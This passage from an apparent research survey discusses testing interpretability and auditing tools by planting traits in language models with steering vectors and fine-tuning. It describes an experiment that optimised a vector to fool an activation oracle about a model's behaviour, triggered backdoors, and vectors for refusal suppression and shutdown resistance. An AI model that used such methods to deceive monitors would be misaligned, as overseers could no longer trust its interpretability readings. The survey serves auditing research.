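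A planted trait gives a less clean test of introspection than a brief injection. The vector acts on every answer, so the model can learn about its trait by reading what it has already written. The vector may also produce the right self-description directly. In Lindsey's example, a model is steered to say "love" and asked what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" without having recognised anything about its own state. If the invented risk-averse model calls itself cautious, this shows that asking works on this copy, but not that the model can inspect its own values. Scoring only the first word of the answer, and wording half the questions so that the right answer is no, would remove some of the simpler explanations.

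Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, raise a more basic objection to the injection experiments. If a test has only injected and normal trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They therefore added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations unchanged.

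Gemma 3 27B, when it could answer only "injection" or "no injection", reported an injection in 10.9% of real injection trials and in none of the normal trials, which resembles Claude's pattern. But it also reported an injection in 48.5% of the trials in which only the prompt was unusual.

The researchers then offered "altered prompt" as a third answer. With one of their two wordings, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

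| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Altered prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a vector | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Altered the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama reported some kind of interference in 78% of the injection trials and 34% of the normal ones, so it did detect something. But it attributed the injections to the prompt almost as often as to its activations. With the other wording, its answers were near chance.

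Singh and colleagues could not run Claude with altered activations, and Claude might do better than the models they tested. In another of Lindsey's experiments, Claude could copy a sentence correctly while naming a word injected over it, so it does not simply mistake injected concepts for text. But Lindsey did not ask Claude in that task where the concept had come from. Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two options is not evidence of introspection, and they leave open whether models have it.

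Their objection applies to other methods too. If a testbed contains only steered and unsteered copies, any method that reacts to unusual activations can pass without detecting the trait. The testbed also needs copies whose activations are unusual for other reasons.

### Tools that put activations into words

Some tools use a second language model to describe activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned copies of several models to answer questions about activations from the originals, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained each copy on about a million examples. To show the oracle a vector v, they add it to the activation h of a placeholder token in an early layer:

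h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The formula rescales v to the length of h, so an oracle that receives αv alone gets the same input whatever the dose. Giving the oracle an activation from the steered model is a much harder test. In the invented model, v has length 8, so adding it to a perpendicular activation of length 128 gives a sum whose cosine similarity with v is only 0.06. A tester therefore has to report which of the two inputs the oracle received.

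Steering uses the same formula. Because the oracle is a copy of the model with extra training, the vector v might push it to mention a concept, as it pushes the original. The oracle could then answer correctly because v steered it, without having read v. Giving v to a copy without the extra training would control for this.

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, included that control in the largest of these tests. They trained a model, the inverter, to take a direction and write text that strongly activates it. Its reward was based on the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activations that its text produced in the original Qwen3.6-27B. They did not train the inverter on steering vectors.

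The researchers then made two sets of steering vectors. For 334 concepts from a public collection called AxBench, they subtracted the average activation on 48 texts without the concept from the average on 48 texts with it. For 119 behaviours, including psychopathy and resistance to shutdown, they trained vectors to make the model prefer statements typical of the behaviour, using a method called BiPO. A judge model read eight texts from each tool and chose the matching description from ten options:

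| What the judge read | 334 AxBench concepts | 119 BiPO behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter's texts | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Descriptions by a natural-language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Closest passages in a large collection of text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| The steered model's own texts | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| Labelled texts that express the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| Texts by an untrained copy given the vector | 19.5% | 13.2% |

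A natural-language autoencoder learns to describe an activation well enough for a second model to reconstruct the activation from that description. Compared with the 10% that guessing would score, the untrained copy's results suggest that steering the tool explains little of its success.

The comparison with the steered model's own texts matters most for auditing. On the AxBench concepts, the two best tools named more vectors than the judge could identify from those texts. On the BiPO behaviours, which are closer to values, they did no better, so seeing the vector itself gave the judge no clear advantage over reading the texts.

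The researchers steered strongly, adding a vector as long as a typical activation. At a quarter of that strength, the judge identified only 31% of the concepts and 24% of the behaviours from the steered texts. The tools received the vector at a fixed length, so their results did not depend on the steering strength. The tools could therefore be most useful for weak traits, if the tester can isolate the vector.

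The AxBench test is also partly circular. Its vectors are differences between average activations on texts, and the inverter was trained to find texts whose activations match a vector. The BiPO vectors are a fairer test because they were trained on preferences. The inverter scored 12 points lower on them, although the two sets also had different kinds of answer options.

Choosing from ten descriptions is easier than auditing a model, because an auditor has no list to choose from. Even with a list, a judge can mistake a planted trait for its opposite. For a vector that steered towards removing safety precautions, a third tool returned words such as "freedom" and "restrictions", and the judge chose the description of endorsing oversight.

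*Dreaming Vectors*, an online account of about 20 hours' work, tested whether a vector can fool an activation oracle. It asked the oracle for Gemma 2 9B what group of animals the model was thinking about, and adjusted a vector step by step until the oracle gave "Bird" a probability above 99%. The vector also steered Gemma itself. With the vector added, Gemma listed a sparrow, a robin and three other birds when asked for five animals.

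The author then optimised another vector to make the oracle confident about birds while changing Gemma's final activations on neutral prompts as little as possible. The oracle was just as confident as before, but Gemma listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. With the vector at more than three times the strength, Gemma's output became repetitive and still included no birds.

This result held in three attempts, but the deception worked reliably only for birds. The question also presupposed that Gemma was thinking about some animal. Such a vector is unlikely to arise by accident, so the experiment shows that the oracle can be wrong about behaviour but doesn't measure how often this happens. Vectors like this would make good decoys in a testbed, because a tool that reports the trait would describe the vector but be wrong about what the model does.

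### Probes built from unrelated data

A probe gives a fairer test if its training data are unrelated to the contrast set used to compute the steering vector v. After the test, the tester can check for remaining overlap by computing the cosine similarity between v and the probe's direction w. If activations have 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two random directions has a standard deviation of about 1/√4096 ≈ 0.016, so a value of 0.1 is far more than chance would produce.

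Even then, the tester should subtract the built-in rise, α(w·v), from any rise in the probe's score at a later layer. Suppose the probe has a cosine of 0.1 with the invented v, which gives a built-in rise of 0.8, and its score rises by 3.0 at layer 20. The remaining 2.2 comes from how layers 16 to 20 responded to v. If this remainder grows with the dose and does not appear with random vectors, the probe has detected something the experimenter did not put there directly.

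### Model diffing

Since simple subtraction recovers αv, a steered testbed can test how well a diffing method interprets a change, but not how well it finds one.

Fine-tuning does not usually shift a model's activations in the same way on every prompt. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, mixed with an equal share of ordinary chat to make the traces of training less obvious. They gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same harmless prompt. The oracle identified the subject of the training about as well as earlier interpretability methods did, but the difference it received could vary from prompt to prompt.

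De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested their inverter on a plant that falls between steering and ordinary fine-tuning. A rank-one LoRA adds the matrix baᵀ to one weight matrix, so for an input x it adds

(a·x) b

to that matrix's output. The direction b never changes, but its strength depends on the input. The researchers trained 32 of these additions to produce a short list of words after a trigger such as "Norway". On the trigger prompts, they subtracted the original model's activations from the altered model's and gave the difference to the inverter. At two later layers, 73% of its texts named the hidden words. For 16 more additions with three-digit codes as triggers, the figure was only about 20%.

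With a plant of this kind, a tester has to search for the change. The additions with word triggers responded to just 2% of ordinary sentences, so comparing the models only on ordinary sentences would reveal almost nothing.

### A protocol against circularity

In the steering experiments above, the people who made the vectors also ran the tests. A stricter protocol would give these jobs to separate teams. The planting team would choose the traits, write the contrast sets and make the vectors. The testing team would commit to its methods and pass marks before receiving any models.

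The planting team should withhold its recipe for making steering vectors, as well as its contrast texts and list of traits. Changing only the concepts is not enough, because the detector in *Steering Awareness* succeeded mainly on vectors that resembled those from its training recipe. The team can use average differences to make the vectors for half the traits and preference training for the other half, then compare the results.

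For a test with eight traits, the testers might receive these copies:

| Copies | What the planting team does | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Adds each trait's vector at three doses | The trait |
| 8 | Adds each trait's vector only in some conversations | The trait and when it appears |
| 8 | Adds a vector for a neighbouring trait, such as pessimism | The neighbouring trait |
| 8 | Puts each trait in a system prompt that testers cannot see | The trait, but no added vector |
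| 24 | Adds random vectors | No planted trait |
| 4 | Changes nothing | No planted trait |

The four unchanged copies are identical, so they mainly show whether a method gives consistent answers. The random vectors give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate, but even if a method raises no false alarms on 24 of them, its true rate could still be about 12%.

Random vectors are also easy to tell apart from real ones, because they lack whatever the contrast set has in common. Vectors computed from scrambled labels are more realistic decoys, but they may still contain the trait. *SteerCheck* shows how to estimate the danger in advance. If dᵢ is the activation difference for pair i and u is the direction of the average difference, the cosine similarity between a decoy and the real vector has a standard deviation of roughly

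A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where rms is the square root of the average square. A is large when the individual differences lie mostly along the average one, and adding more pairs does not automatically reduce it. Across 21 combinations of behaviour, model and layer, the measured standard deviation was never below 0.44. The planting team can subtract each decoy's component along v, but it should still measure the decoy's behaviour before recording it as free of the trait.

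The number of decoys limits how strong a conclusion the planting team can draw about its own vectors. If v has a larger effect than all B random decoy vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1). *SteerCheck* compared its vector with three families of decoys and corrected for the three tests, which raised the minimum to 3/(B + 1). Its first run had only 100 decoys per family, so it could not have reached the required 0.01, which takes at least 299 per family.

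The team should match decoys to real vectors by how much they disturb the model, not by length. For small doses, the change in the model's predictions, measured as KL divergence, is approximately

½ α² vᵀFv

where the matrix F records how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the activations. Doubling the dose therefore roughly quadruples the disturbance. For the trait vectors themselves, the team can choose doses by behaviour, for example to raise safe choices from 30% to 40%, 60% and 80%.

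Some plants should not be a constant vector. The team could reverse the vector's sign between topics, or use a rank-one addition that responds only to certain topics. It should also include one trait that is easy to find. To confirm that its strict test could be passed, *SteerCheck* used a vector that made models continue English text in French, and the vector passed on both models. If a method misses a plant this easy, the testers should look for a fault in the set-up before blaming the method.

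### Scoring by prediction

Matching a tester's words to the answer key requires judgement, and automatic judges can be unreliable. *SteerCheck*'s automatic judge agreed too poorly with three human raters to pass its calibration check. Teams can avoid much of this problem by asking testers to predict what each copy will do on new prompts.

*Would this change your answer?* measures a tool by how much it improves a predictor's forecasts over those of a predictor without the tool. In the invented case, both predictors could forecast the probability that the model takes the certain payment. A standard penalty is the squared difference between the forecast p and the outcome, which is 1 for the safe choice and 0 for the gamble. If the model chooses safely 80% of the time, the average penalty is

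(p − 0.8)² + 0.16

A predictor who knows only the original model forecasts 30% and receives an average penalty of 0.41. If a tool reports a preference for guaranteed payments and the predictor raises the forecast to 70%, the penalty falls to 0.17, close to the minimum of 0.16. Predictors with and without the tool should see the same sample of the model's answers, or the tool will get credit for information already in those answers.

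This scoring also rewards a tester who finds a side effect that the planting team missed, provided that the new prompts include situations where it affects the model's behavior. The prompts should also distinguish between rival explanations. If the invented model takes a certain $1 over a 50% chance of $1,000, a tester who reported an attraction to the word "certain" will forecast that choice better than one who reported risk aversion, even if the planting team wrote "risk-averse" in its answer key.

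## Does steering put a model into states it would never reach by itself?

If steering makes a model's activations abnormal, a method can pass the test by detecting the steering instead of the trait, much as Fonseca Rivera and Africa's models learned to detect injected vectors. The method can also fail for a reason that would not arise in practice. Probes and activation oracles learn from ordinary activations, so their readings on abnormal ones may be meaningless, even if they would detect the same trait in a trained model.

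Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use a tiny network to show how steering can produce the right behaviour by an abnormal route. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and answers A if any of three internal units is active. One unit computes

max(0, x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

which is zero for every natural input of either class. Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the class B input (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This unit's output rises to 0.5, the other two units stay at zero, and the network answers A. A tool that looked for class A in the units that natural class A inputs activate would find nothing.

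Grant and colleagues also found that adding average differences moved a real language model's activations measurably away from their natural distribution. The shift need not matter, since part of it may have no effect on later layers.

### States that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, with probability one, no prompt can put the unsteered model into the state that steering produces.

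A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so one could number all possible prompts 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. The activations that prompts can produce therefore form a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a random shift from one of them almost surely gives an activation that no prompt produces.

Real steering vectors are not random, because experimenters compute them from the model's own activations. The theorem for difference-of-means vectors deals with this by treating the vector as a function of the model's weights, Θ. For a steered prompt s and a candidate match s′, let

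g(Θ) = ‖h(s′; Θ) − h̃(s; Θ)‖²

where h is a natural activation and h̃ a steered one. The two match only if g(Θ) = 0. If the network's activation functions are smooth enough, g is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero on a set so thin that random weights almost surely miss it. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights for which g is not zero.

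Mishra and colleagues construct such weights for every way two prompts can differ. In one case, they switch off everything except the numbers that mark a token's position, so the activation depends only on the prompt's length. The proof assumes that the contrast set contains prompts with varied lengths and tokens, as ordinary contrast sets do. The proof also covers trained models because, by an earlier result, the property still holds after a finite number of training steps.

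An experimenter could also force a match by setting the vector to the exact difference between two prompts' activations. Another theorem shows that the activations then almost surely differ at the next token, so no prompt can reproduce the steered model's activations through a whole answer.

The researchers also searched for matching prompts in small chat versions of Llama (1 billion parameters), Qwen (0.5 billion) and Gemma (1 billion). They steered these models with a vector that suppresses refusals and one for an "evil" persona, using ten prompts for each. The SipIt algorithm rebuilds a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary at each position. It recovered the prompts from natural activations, where the best match was at a distance of about zero, but always failed at the first token on steered activations because even the closest candidate was clearly too far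 away.

When the researchers accepted the closest token anyway, they mostly recovered the original prompt, even at high steering strengths. They conclude that steering causes shifts that no other prompt reproduces. But the result also means that the steered activations stayed closer to their starting points than to the activations of other tokens. This would also hold in the invented risk-averse model, where two unrelated activations lie about 2√(2 × 4,096) ≈ 181 units apart and steering moves each one by only 8.

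SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, so the researchers also tried longer prompts, placing up to 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests before a new request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama tended to comply, as it does when steered. But its activations moved further from the steered ones as the researchers added examples. In the other models, the distance grew only slightly. This is weak evidence that prompting and steering work differently, because 64 examples change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusal, and the total distance includes all of those changes. Comparing shifts along the refusal vector would have been fairer.

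### Unreachable does not mean far away

The theorems hold for any steering strength except zero. Adding a random fraction to 3 almost surely gives a number that isn't whole, whether the fraction is near a half or near a billionth. In the same way, steering with α = 0.000000001 produces an unreachable state, even though its difference from the original is too small to measure. Mishra and colleagues do not establish how close natural activations can come to steered ones.

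The proofs also assume exact real numbers, while computers round. An activation of 2,048 numbers stored in 16 bits each can take at most 2³²⁷⁶⁸ values. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows more 2,000-token prompts than that, so counting alone no longer rules out a prompt that matches a single activation. The researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover rounding, but they also found no matches in a version of Llama with 4-bit weights.

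Even if a model can't reach a steered state by itself, it may still be able to produce the same behaviour. When the researchers made Llama-3-8B-Instruct begin its answers with the word "Here", it complied with 93% of harmful requests, up from 4% and close to the 99% they achieved by steering. A version trained to resist such manipulation complied with 0% when its answers began with "Here" and 91% when steered, so some steered behaviours may be much harder to reach through text.

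For testbeds, the relevant comparison is with trained models, and the same reasoning seems to apply to them. Let Θ′ be the weights after fine-tuning. The original model still has only countably many natural activations, and after a tiny random change to Θ′, the fine-tuned model's activations would almost surely match none of them. A full proof would have to allow for the fact that Θ′ depends on Θ. The argument also fails at layers before the first changed weight, where both models compute the same thing. But if the argument holds at the other layers, prompts to the original model can reach neither the steered states nor the trained ones there, and the theorems give no reason to prefer trained models over steered ones.

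If the vector is stored as a bias, the edited model adds αv as part of its own computation, so a prompt alone produces every state that testers observe in it. Testers then need to know how far these states lie from ordinary ones, and in which direction.

### How large the push is

We can judge the size of a steering vector by comparing it with the change that occurs in the model when it does the task without steering. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) made this comparison for two word tasks. They gave Qwen ten examples of turning present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama ten English words with their Spanish translations. They then shuffled the answers in a second version of each prompt, which hid the task, and steered the models to do the task despite the shuffled examples.

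In Qwen, the effective vectors were 77 times as long as the median natural change and produced 54% of the effect of copying in the natural activations at the steered layer and all later ones. In Llama, they were 26 times as long and produced 82% of the effect. Shortened to the natural length, the vectors produced less than 2%. But copying in the natural activation at only the steered layer had almost no effect either. This suggests that the models normally do the task through changes at many layers, and that a vector at one layer has to be oversized to make up for the missing changes at the others.

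These ratios probably overstate the problem for persona vectors. Shih and colleagues chose settings where steering worked well, steered only the last token of the prompt, and built their vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads. But a persona vector at α = 1 is exactly as long as the natural difference between its two groups of answers.

Adding v can still overshoot. If the invented model's ordinary answers lie halfway between the cautious and bold averages, they are 4 units from the cautious average. Adding v moves them 8 units in the cautious direction, which puts them 4 units past that average.

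### Straight lines through curved regions

A steering push of natural length can still produce unnatural activations if the natural ones lie along a curve. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) studied questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop in the order of the week.

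Steering from one day's average to another's along a straight line cuts across the loop. If the days were evenly spaced on a circle of radius r, the midpoint between two days separated by an angle θ would lie

r(1 − cos(θ/2))

inside the circle. That is 0.10r for neighbouring days but 0.78r for days three apart, so long steps leave the curve far more than short ones.

The researchers compared straight-line steering with manifold steering, which follows a smooth curve fitted through the averages. Along the curve, the model's answer moved through the days in order. Along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and in some tasks unrelated words became likelier than any single correct type of answer near the midpoint. To measure how natural the outputs were, they fitted a second curve to the model's unsteered output probabilities and added up how far each path strayed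 from it:

| Task | Straight line | Along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, give an example of an unnatural output. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, which the model learned to continue with the right mean and spread. They steered it from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 700. Halfway along the straight line, the mean was 500, as intended, but the spread was much too large. Steering along the curved path instead kept the spread close to its original value.

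When experimenters plant a trait at several doses, the intermediate doses may be the least natural, because the ends of the straight line are natural averages. If caution behaved like the means in this experiment, half a dose could make a model erratic instead of mildly cautious.

Caution may not behave this way, since neither study tested character traits. Weekdays and numbers have a known order, which researchers can use to fit the curve. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* instead recovers the curved region from the data, which might extend the method to traits without an obvious order. But any steering that follows a curve must change the activations differently at each point, so an experimenter could not store it as a single bias.

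### A prompt pushes some tokens more than others

Steered activations can also be compared with those that a prompt produces. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) had a model write an answer under an instruction to show a trait, then ran the model on the same answer without the instruction. The difference between the two sets of activations shows how the instruction changes each token's activations. In Llama-3.2-3B, an instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas a standard steering vector makes the same change at every token.

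The researchers measured how well steering reproduces a prompt's effect with a relative error:

‖Δ_prompt − Δ_steer‖ / ‖Δ_prompt‖

where each Δ is a change in activations. The error is 0 for a perfect imitation and 1 for no steering at all. Vectors added at a single layer had errors above 1 at that layer, so they resembled prompting less than doing nothing did. Tokens that the prompt barely moves can account for much of this. If a prompt moves one token by 10 units and another by 1, a constant push of 5.5 in the same direction has errors of 0.45 and 4.5.

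To imitate prompting more closely, they trained a small function to set the strength for each token:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine which tokens receive it. At a fixed level of coherence, steering this way raised the average score for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating behaviour in Llama 3.1 8B from 49.8 with standard persona vectors to 98.8. A constant vector trained the same way scored 89.0, so most of the gain came from training the direction. Varying the strength by token added about 10 to 12 points in each of the three models tested.

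An experimenter could build this into a testbed by adding the equivalent of one neuron to the layer. That would make the activations more natural, but it wouldn't make the trait more like a value, because the resulting model imitates an instructed model, which may only be playing a role.

### How later layers respond

Later layers may undo some of the abnormality. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared natural activations with random artificial ones drawn to have the same mean and covariance. Natural activations grew moderately longer in the next layer, while artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer in each model, a simple threshold on this change in length separated the two with an AUROC of 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. As the artificial activations passed through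 more layers, their changes in length became more like those of natural activations.

Finlayson and colleagues conclude that natural activations lie in "basins" that the layers pull other states towards, and that steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. When they steered only the first token of Llama 3 8B's answer to a harmless question, the model refused, and the activations of later tokens fell into the same basin as natural refusals. They may have stayed there because the preceding text already contained the start of a refusal.

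Heyman and Vandeputte's measurements fit this account, because the error of single-layer steering fell below 1 in later layers. Shih and colleagues' results fit it less well. When they subtracted their vector a few layers after adding it, its task-specific effect disappeared, so the model had not yet converted the added vector into a lasting state of its own. Their vectors were unusually large, though, and nobody seems to have run the same test on persona vectors.

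### What a builder should report

No single number captures how natural a steered state is. In the invented model, where v is 8 units long and activations have a standard deviation of 2 in each of 4,096 directions, the main measurements come out very differently:

| Measurement | Without v | With v |
|---|---|---|
| Activation norm, ‖h‖ | 128.0 | 128.2 |
| Distance from the natural average, in standard deviations | 64.0 | 64.1 |
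| Average shift along v, in standard deviations | 0 | 4 |
| AUROC of a linear classifier that has learned v | 0.50 | 0.998 |

The norm hardly changes, because v is short and nearly perpendicular to most activations. An unusual norm is a sign of gross oversteering, but an ordinary one is little reassurance. The second row uses the formula

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

where μ is the natural average and Σ the covariance. This distance varies by about 0.7 between natural activations, so a rise of 0.1 is invisible on a single token. A method that knows nothing about v would therefore have trouble noticing the intrusion from one token, while a classifier trained on steered examples would find it easily. In a real model, v may point partly along directions in which activations rarely vary, and the overall distance would then rise much more.

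Finlayson's artificial activations had a natural average and covariance but still behaved abnormally, so the builder should also report how much the next layers lengthen the steered activations. A learned model of normal activations, such as the one in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026), is more flexible and can also move steered activations back towards the natural region. The builder should repeat these measurements at every dose, since capability tends to fall as steering pushes activations further from that region, according to *Why Steering Works* (2026).

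The classifier's score is hard to interpret alone, because cautious and neutral answers should differ even in an unsteered model. A better test trains a classifier to separate the steered model from the original model instructed to be equally cautious, with both processing the same answers. Since both models show the trait, a high AUROC reflects the difference between steering and instruction. The builder can also train a classifier on copies steered with unrelated vectors and test it on the copy with the planted trait. If it flags that copy, it has learned to recognise steering in general, and a method under test could pass by detecting steering instead of the trait.

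## Does training instil a trait in the same way as steering?

An auditor who validates a method on steered models wants it to work on models that acquired their traits in training. The method is more likely to do so if training changes a model's activations much as a steering vector does. Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes has an effect close to adding one fixed vector. In other cases, training changes activations along many directions, or along one direction but only in certain contexts.

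### Fine-tuning that adds one vector

Language models can infer facts that their training data only imply, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. For example, a model trained on the distances from "City 12345" to other cities may afterwards name the city, even though no training example named it. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) identifies a simple mechanism behind several cases of this.

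One of their tasks resembles the invented example of the risk-averse model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B to always choose the safe option, or always the risky one, in made-up scenarios where the options were not labelled as safe or risky. They then tested whether the model identified itself as cautious or risk-taking. In another task, the model learned the inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless codename and had to describe the function.

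The researchers used LoRA with a rank of 64, which means the addition can change a matrix's output in at most 64 independent directions. They applied it only to the MLPs, the parts of each layer that process each token separately. On the risky/safe task, training a single layer worked as well as training them all, and layer 22 worked best. On the city and function tasks, training every layer produced almost no out-of-context reasoning, while training one well-chosen layer produced some for cities and a great deal for functions. Much of the evidence therefore comes from single-layer training, which leaves less room for complicated changes than ordinary fine-tuning does.

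To see what LoRA had learned, Wang and colleagues compared the MLP's output with and without LoRA's addition on 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarity between the resulting differences had an absolute value close to 1 for almost all of the 780 pairs. LoRA was therefore moving activations along nearly the same line whether or not the text was related to the task.

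Absolute cosines do not show how long the pushes were or whether some pointed backwards, so the researchers averaged the directions, scaled the result to the average length of the pushes, and added it as a constant. On the function task, this vector also produced out-of-context reasoning, though it worked less well and less consistently than LoRA. For the model trained to play safe, the ten tokens that the averaged vector most favoured included "cautious", "cautions", "clarinet" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

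Wang and colleagues also trained vectors from scratch with all the original weights frozen. These vectors did as well as LoRA or better on the risky/safe, city and function tasks. The researchers suggest that the original model already represents the concept, and that both kinds of training push activations towards it.

These trained vectors differed somewhat from a stored bias. The researchers added the vector only to the last token before the answer on the risky/safe task, and only to the codename on the other two tasks. They also added it before a normalisation step, so its contribution to the residual stream could vary in size. The evidence for adding one vector at every token comes mainly from the averaged vectors, which worked less well.

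### Different vectors for the same concept

The codename tasks have an obvious guess for the vector that training should learn. For a city, it is the model's average activation on "London" minus its activation on "City 12345". Adding this naive vector worked well in early layers. On the function task, however, the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with their naive counterparts. Five training runs that differed only in random seed also produced vectors with low similarity to one another.

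Even when training amounts to adding a vector, that vector may differ from the one derived from a contrast set. A probe built from the same contrast set could therefore miss the trained vector.

The backdoor task was an exception. Wang and colleagues trained models to choose the risky option when a trigger was present and the safe option otherwise. Adding a learned vector to the last token of every prompt produced this conditional behaviour almost perfectly, although the vector was the same with and without the trigger.

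Attention offers an explanation. A token gathers information from earlier tokens by comparing its query, a vector computed from its activation h, with each earlier token's key k. Leaving out normalisation, the score for token j after steering is

(Q(h + v))·kⱼ = (Qh)·kⱼ + (Qv)·kⱼ

where Q is the matrix that computes queries. The steering vector always adds Qv to the query, but this raises the score much only if the prompt contains a token with a matching key, such as the trigger. When the researchers restored the original queries at all layers, the trigger stopped working, which gives this explanation some preliminary support. However, neither the vector nor LoRA made the models report that they had a backdoor, so the task shows that a constant vector can have conditional effects but is not a successful case of out-of-context reasoning.

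### What a change of weights does to activations

When training changes a weight matrix W by ΔW, its output for an input z becomes

(W + ΔW)z = Wz + ΔW z

The shift ΔW z depends on z, so it generally differs between tokens and prompts. With μ as the average input, it splits into a part that is always the same and a part that varies:

ΔW z = ΔW μ + ΔW(z − μ)

The constant part, ΔW μ, is a steering vector. To judge how much of the shift it accounts for, we can use the ratio

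R = ‖average shift‖² / average of ‖shift‖²

which is 1 if the shift never varies and 0 if it averages out to nothing. For example, a rank-one LoRA produces the shift (a·z)b, which always lies along b. If a·z has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, then R = 100/104, or about 96%, and a constant is a good stand-in. If a·z has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, R is zero, even though every pair of shifts has a cosine similarity of 1 or −1.

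*First-Order Steering* (2026) turns LoRA additions into steering vectors in a similar way. Its approximation of the shift still depends on the input, so it averages the approximation over a set of activations to get a constant vector. This average is the best constant for matching activations, as measured by mean squared error, but it may not be the best for matching behaviour.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, worked out where steering has to act in order to imitate fine-tuning. In most current models, an MLP computes

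MLP(h) = D·m, with m = φ(Gh) ⊙ Uh

where G, U and D are weight matrices, φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number. Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector to h before the MLP. This changes m, and D passes the change on:

change from steering ≈ D·Δm

Fine-tuning G and U also changes m, but fine-tuning D adds a second term:

change from fine-tuning ≈ D·Δm + (ΔD)m

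Steering before the MLP produces no term corresponding to (ΔD)m, while steering after it can add that term directly. The two Δm terms also match less closely than they appear to in the formulas, because in general no single added vector can reproduce the changes to both G and U.

Steering straight after the MLP still leaves out what training changed in the attention heads. In the Llama model that Adila and colleagues measured, the MLP's output was only 40–70% as large as the output of the whole layer. They therefore recommend steering the whole layer's output, which is also where experimenters usually add persona vectors. There, the ideal shift is

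δh = h_FT − h_base

the fine-tuned model's activation minus the original's. Adila and colleagues call this the oracle. Adding it reproduces the fine-tuned activation exactly, but only by definition, because the oracle is a different vector for every token of every prompt. Their equivalence therefore links fine-tuning to shifts that may depend on the input. A standard steering vector may not.

Even input-dependent steering cannot express everything that fine-tuning can, or the reverse. A layer adds something to what it receives, so its output has the form x + F(x). If F itself stays fixed, fine-tuning the weights after it changes how much F(x) contributes but leaves x alone. Steering with a matrix transforms x and F(x) together. Take a single number x and let F(x) = max(0, x), so that the original outputs at x = −1 and x = 1 are −1 and 2. Three possible targets separate the methods:

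| Wanted outputs at x = −1 and x = 1 | Fine-tuning: x + cF(x) | Input-dependent steering: c(x + F(x)) | Constant steering: x + F(x) + c |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 5 | Yes, c = 4 | No | No |
| −2 and 4 | No | Yes, c = 2 | No |
| 0 and 3 | No | No | Yes, c = 1 |

Real fine-tuning is more flexible than this because it can also change F and the layers before it. The example still shows that one constant cannot strengthen the response to some inputs while leaving the response to others unchanged, unless later layers distinguish between those inputs.

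Using a constant vector lowered accuracy moderately. Adila and colleagues trained four models on six tests of reasoning and long-context skills. With small adapters that computed a shift from each activation, average accuracy came within 0.2–0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning. With one constant vector per layer, it fell 1.7–4.7 points short. The largest gap was 11.8 points, for Qwen 3 4B on the long-context task.

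### What a matching score shows

Bias-only training gives similar results in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Sinii and colleagues, whose trained biases equalled full training on one Llama model, made 16 comparisons across four models and two sets of mathematics problems. The biases scored from 6.9 points below full training to 7.9 points above it. LoRA with a rank of only 4 was never more than 3.1 points behind full training, so letting the shift depend on the input closed most of the remaining gaps.

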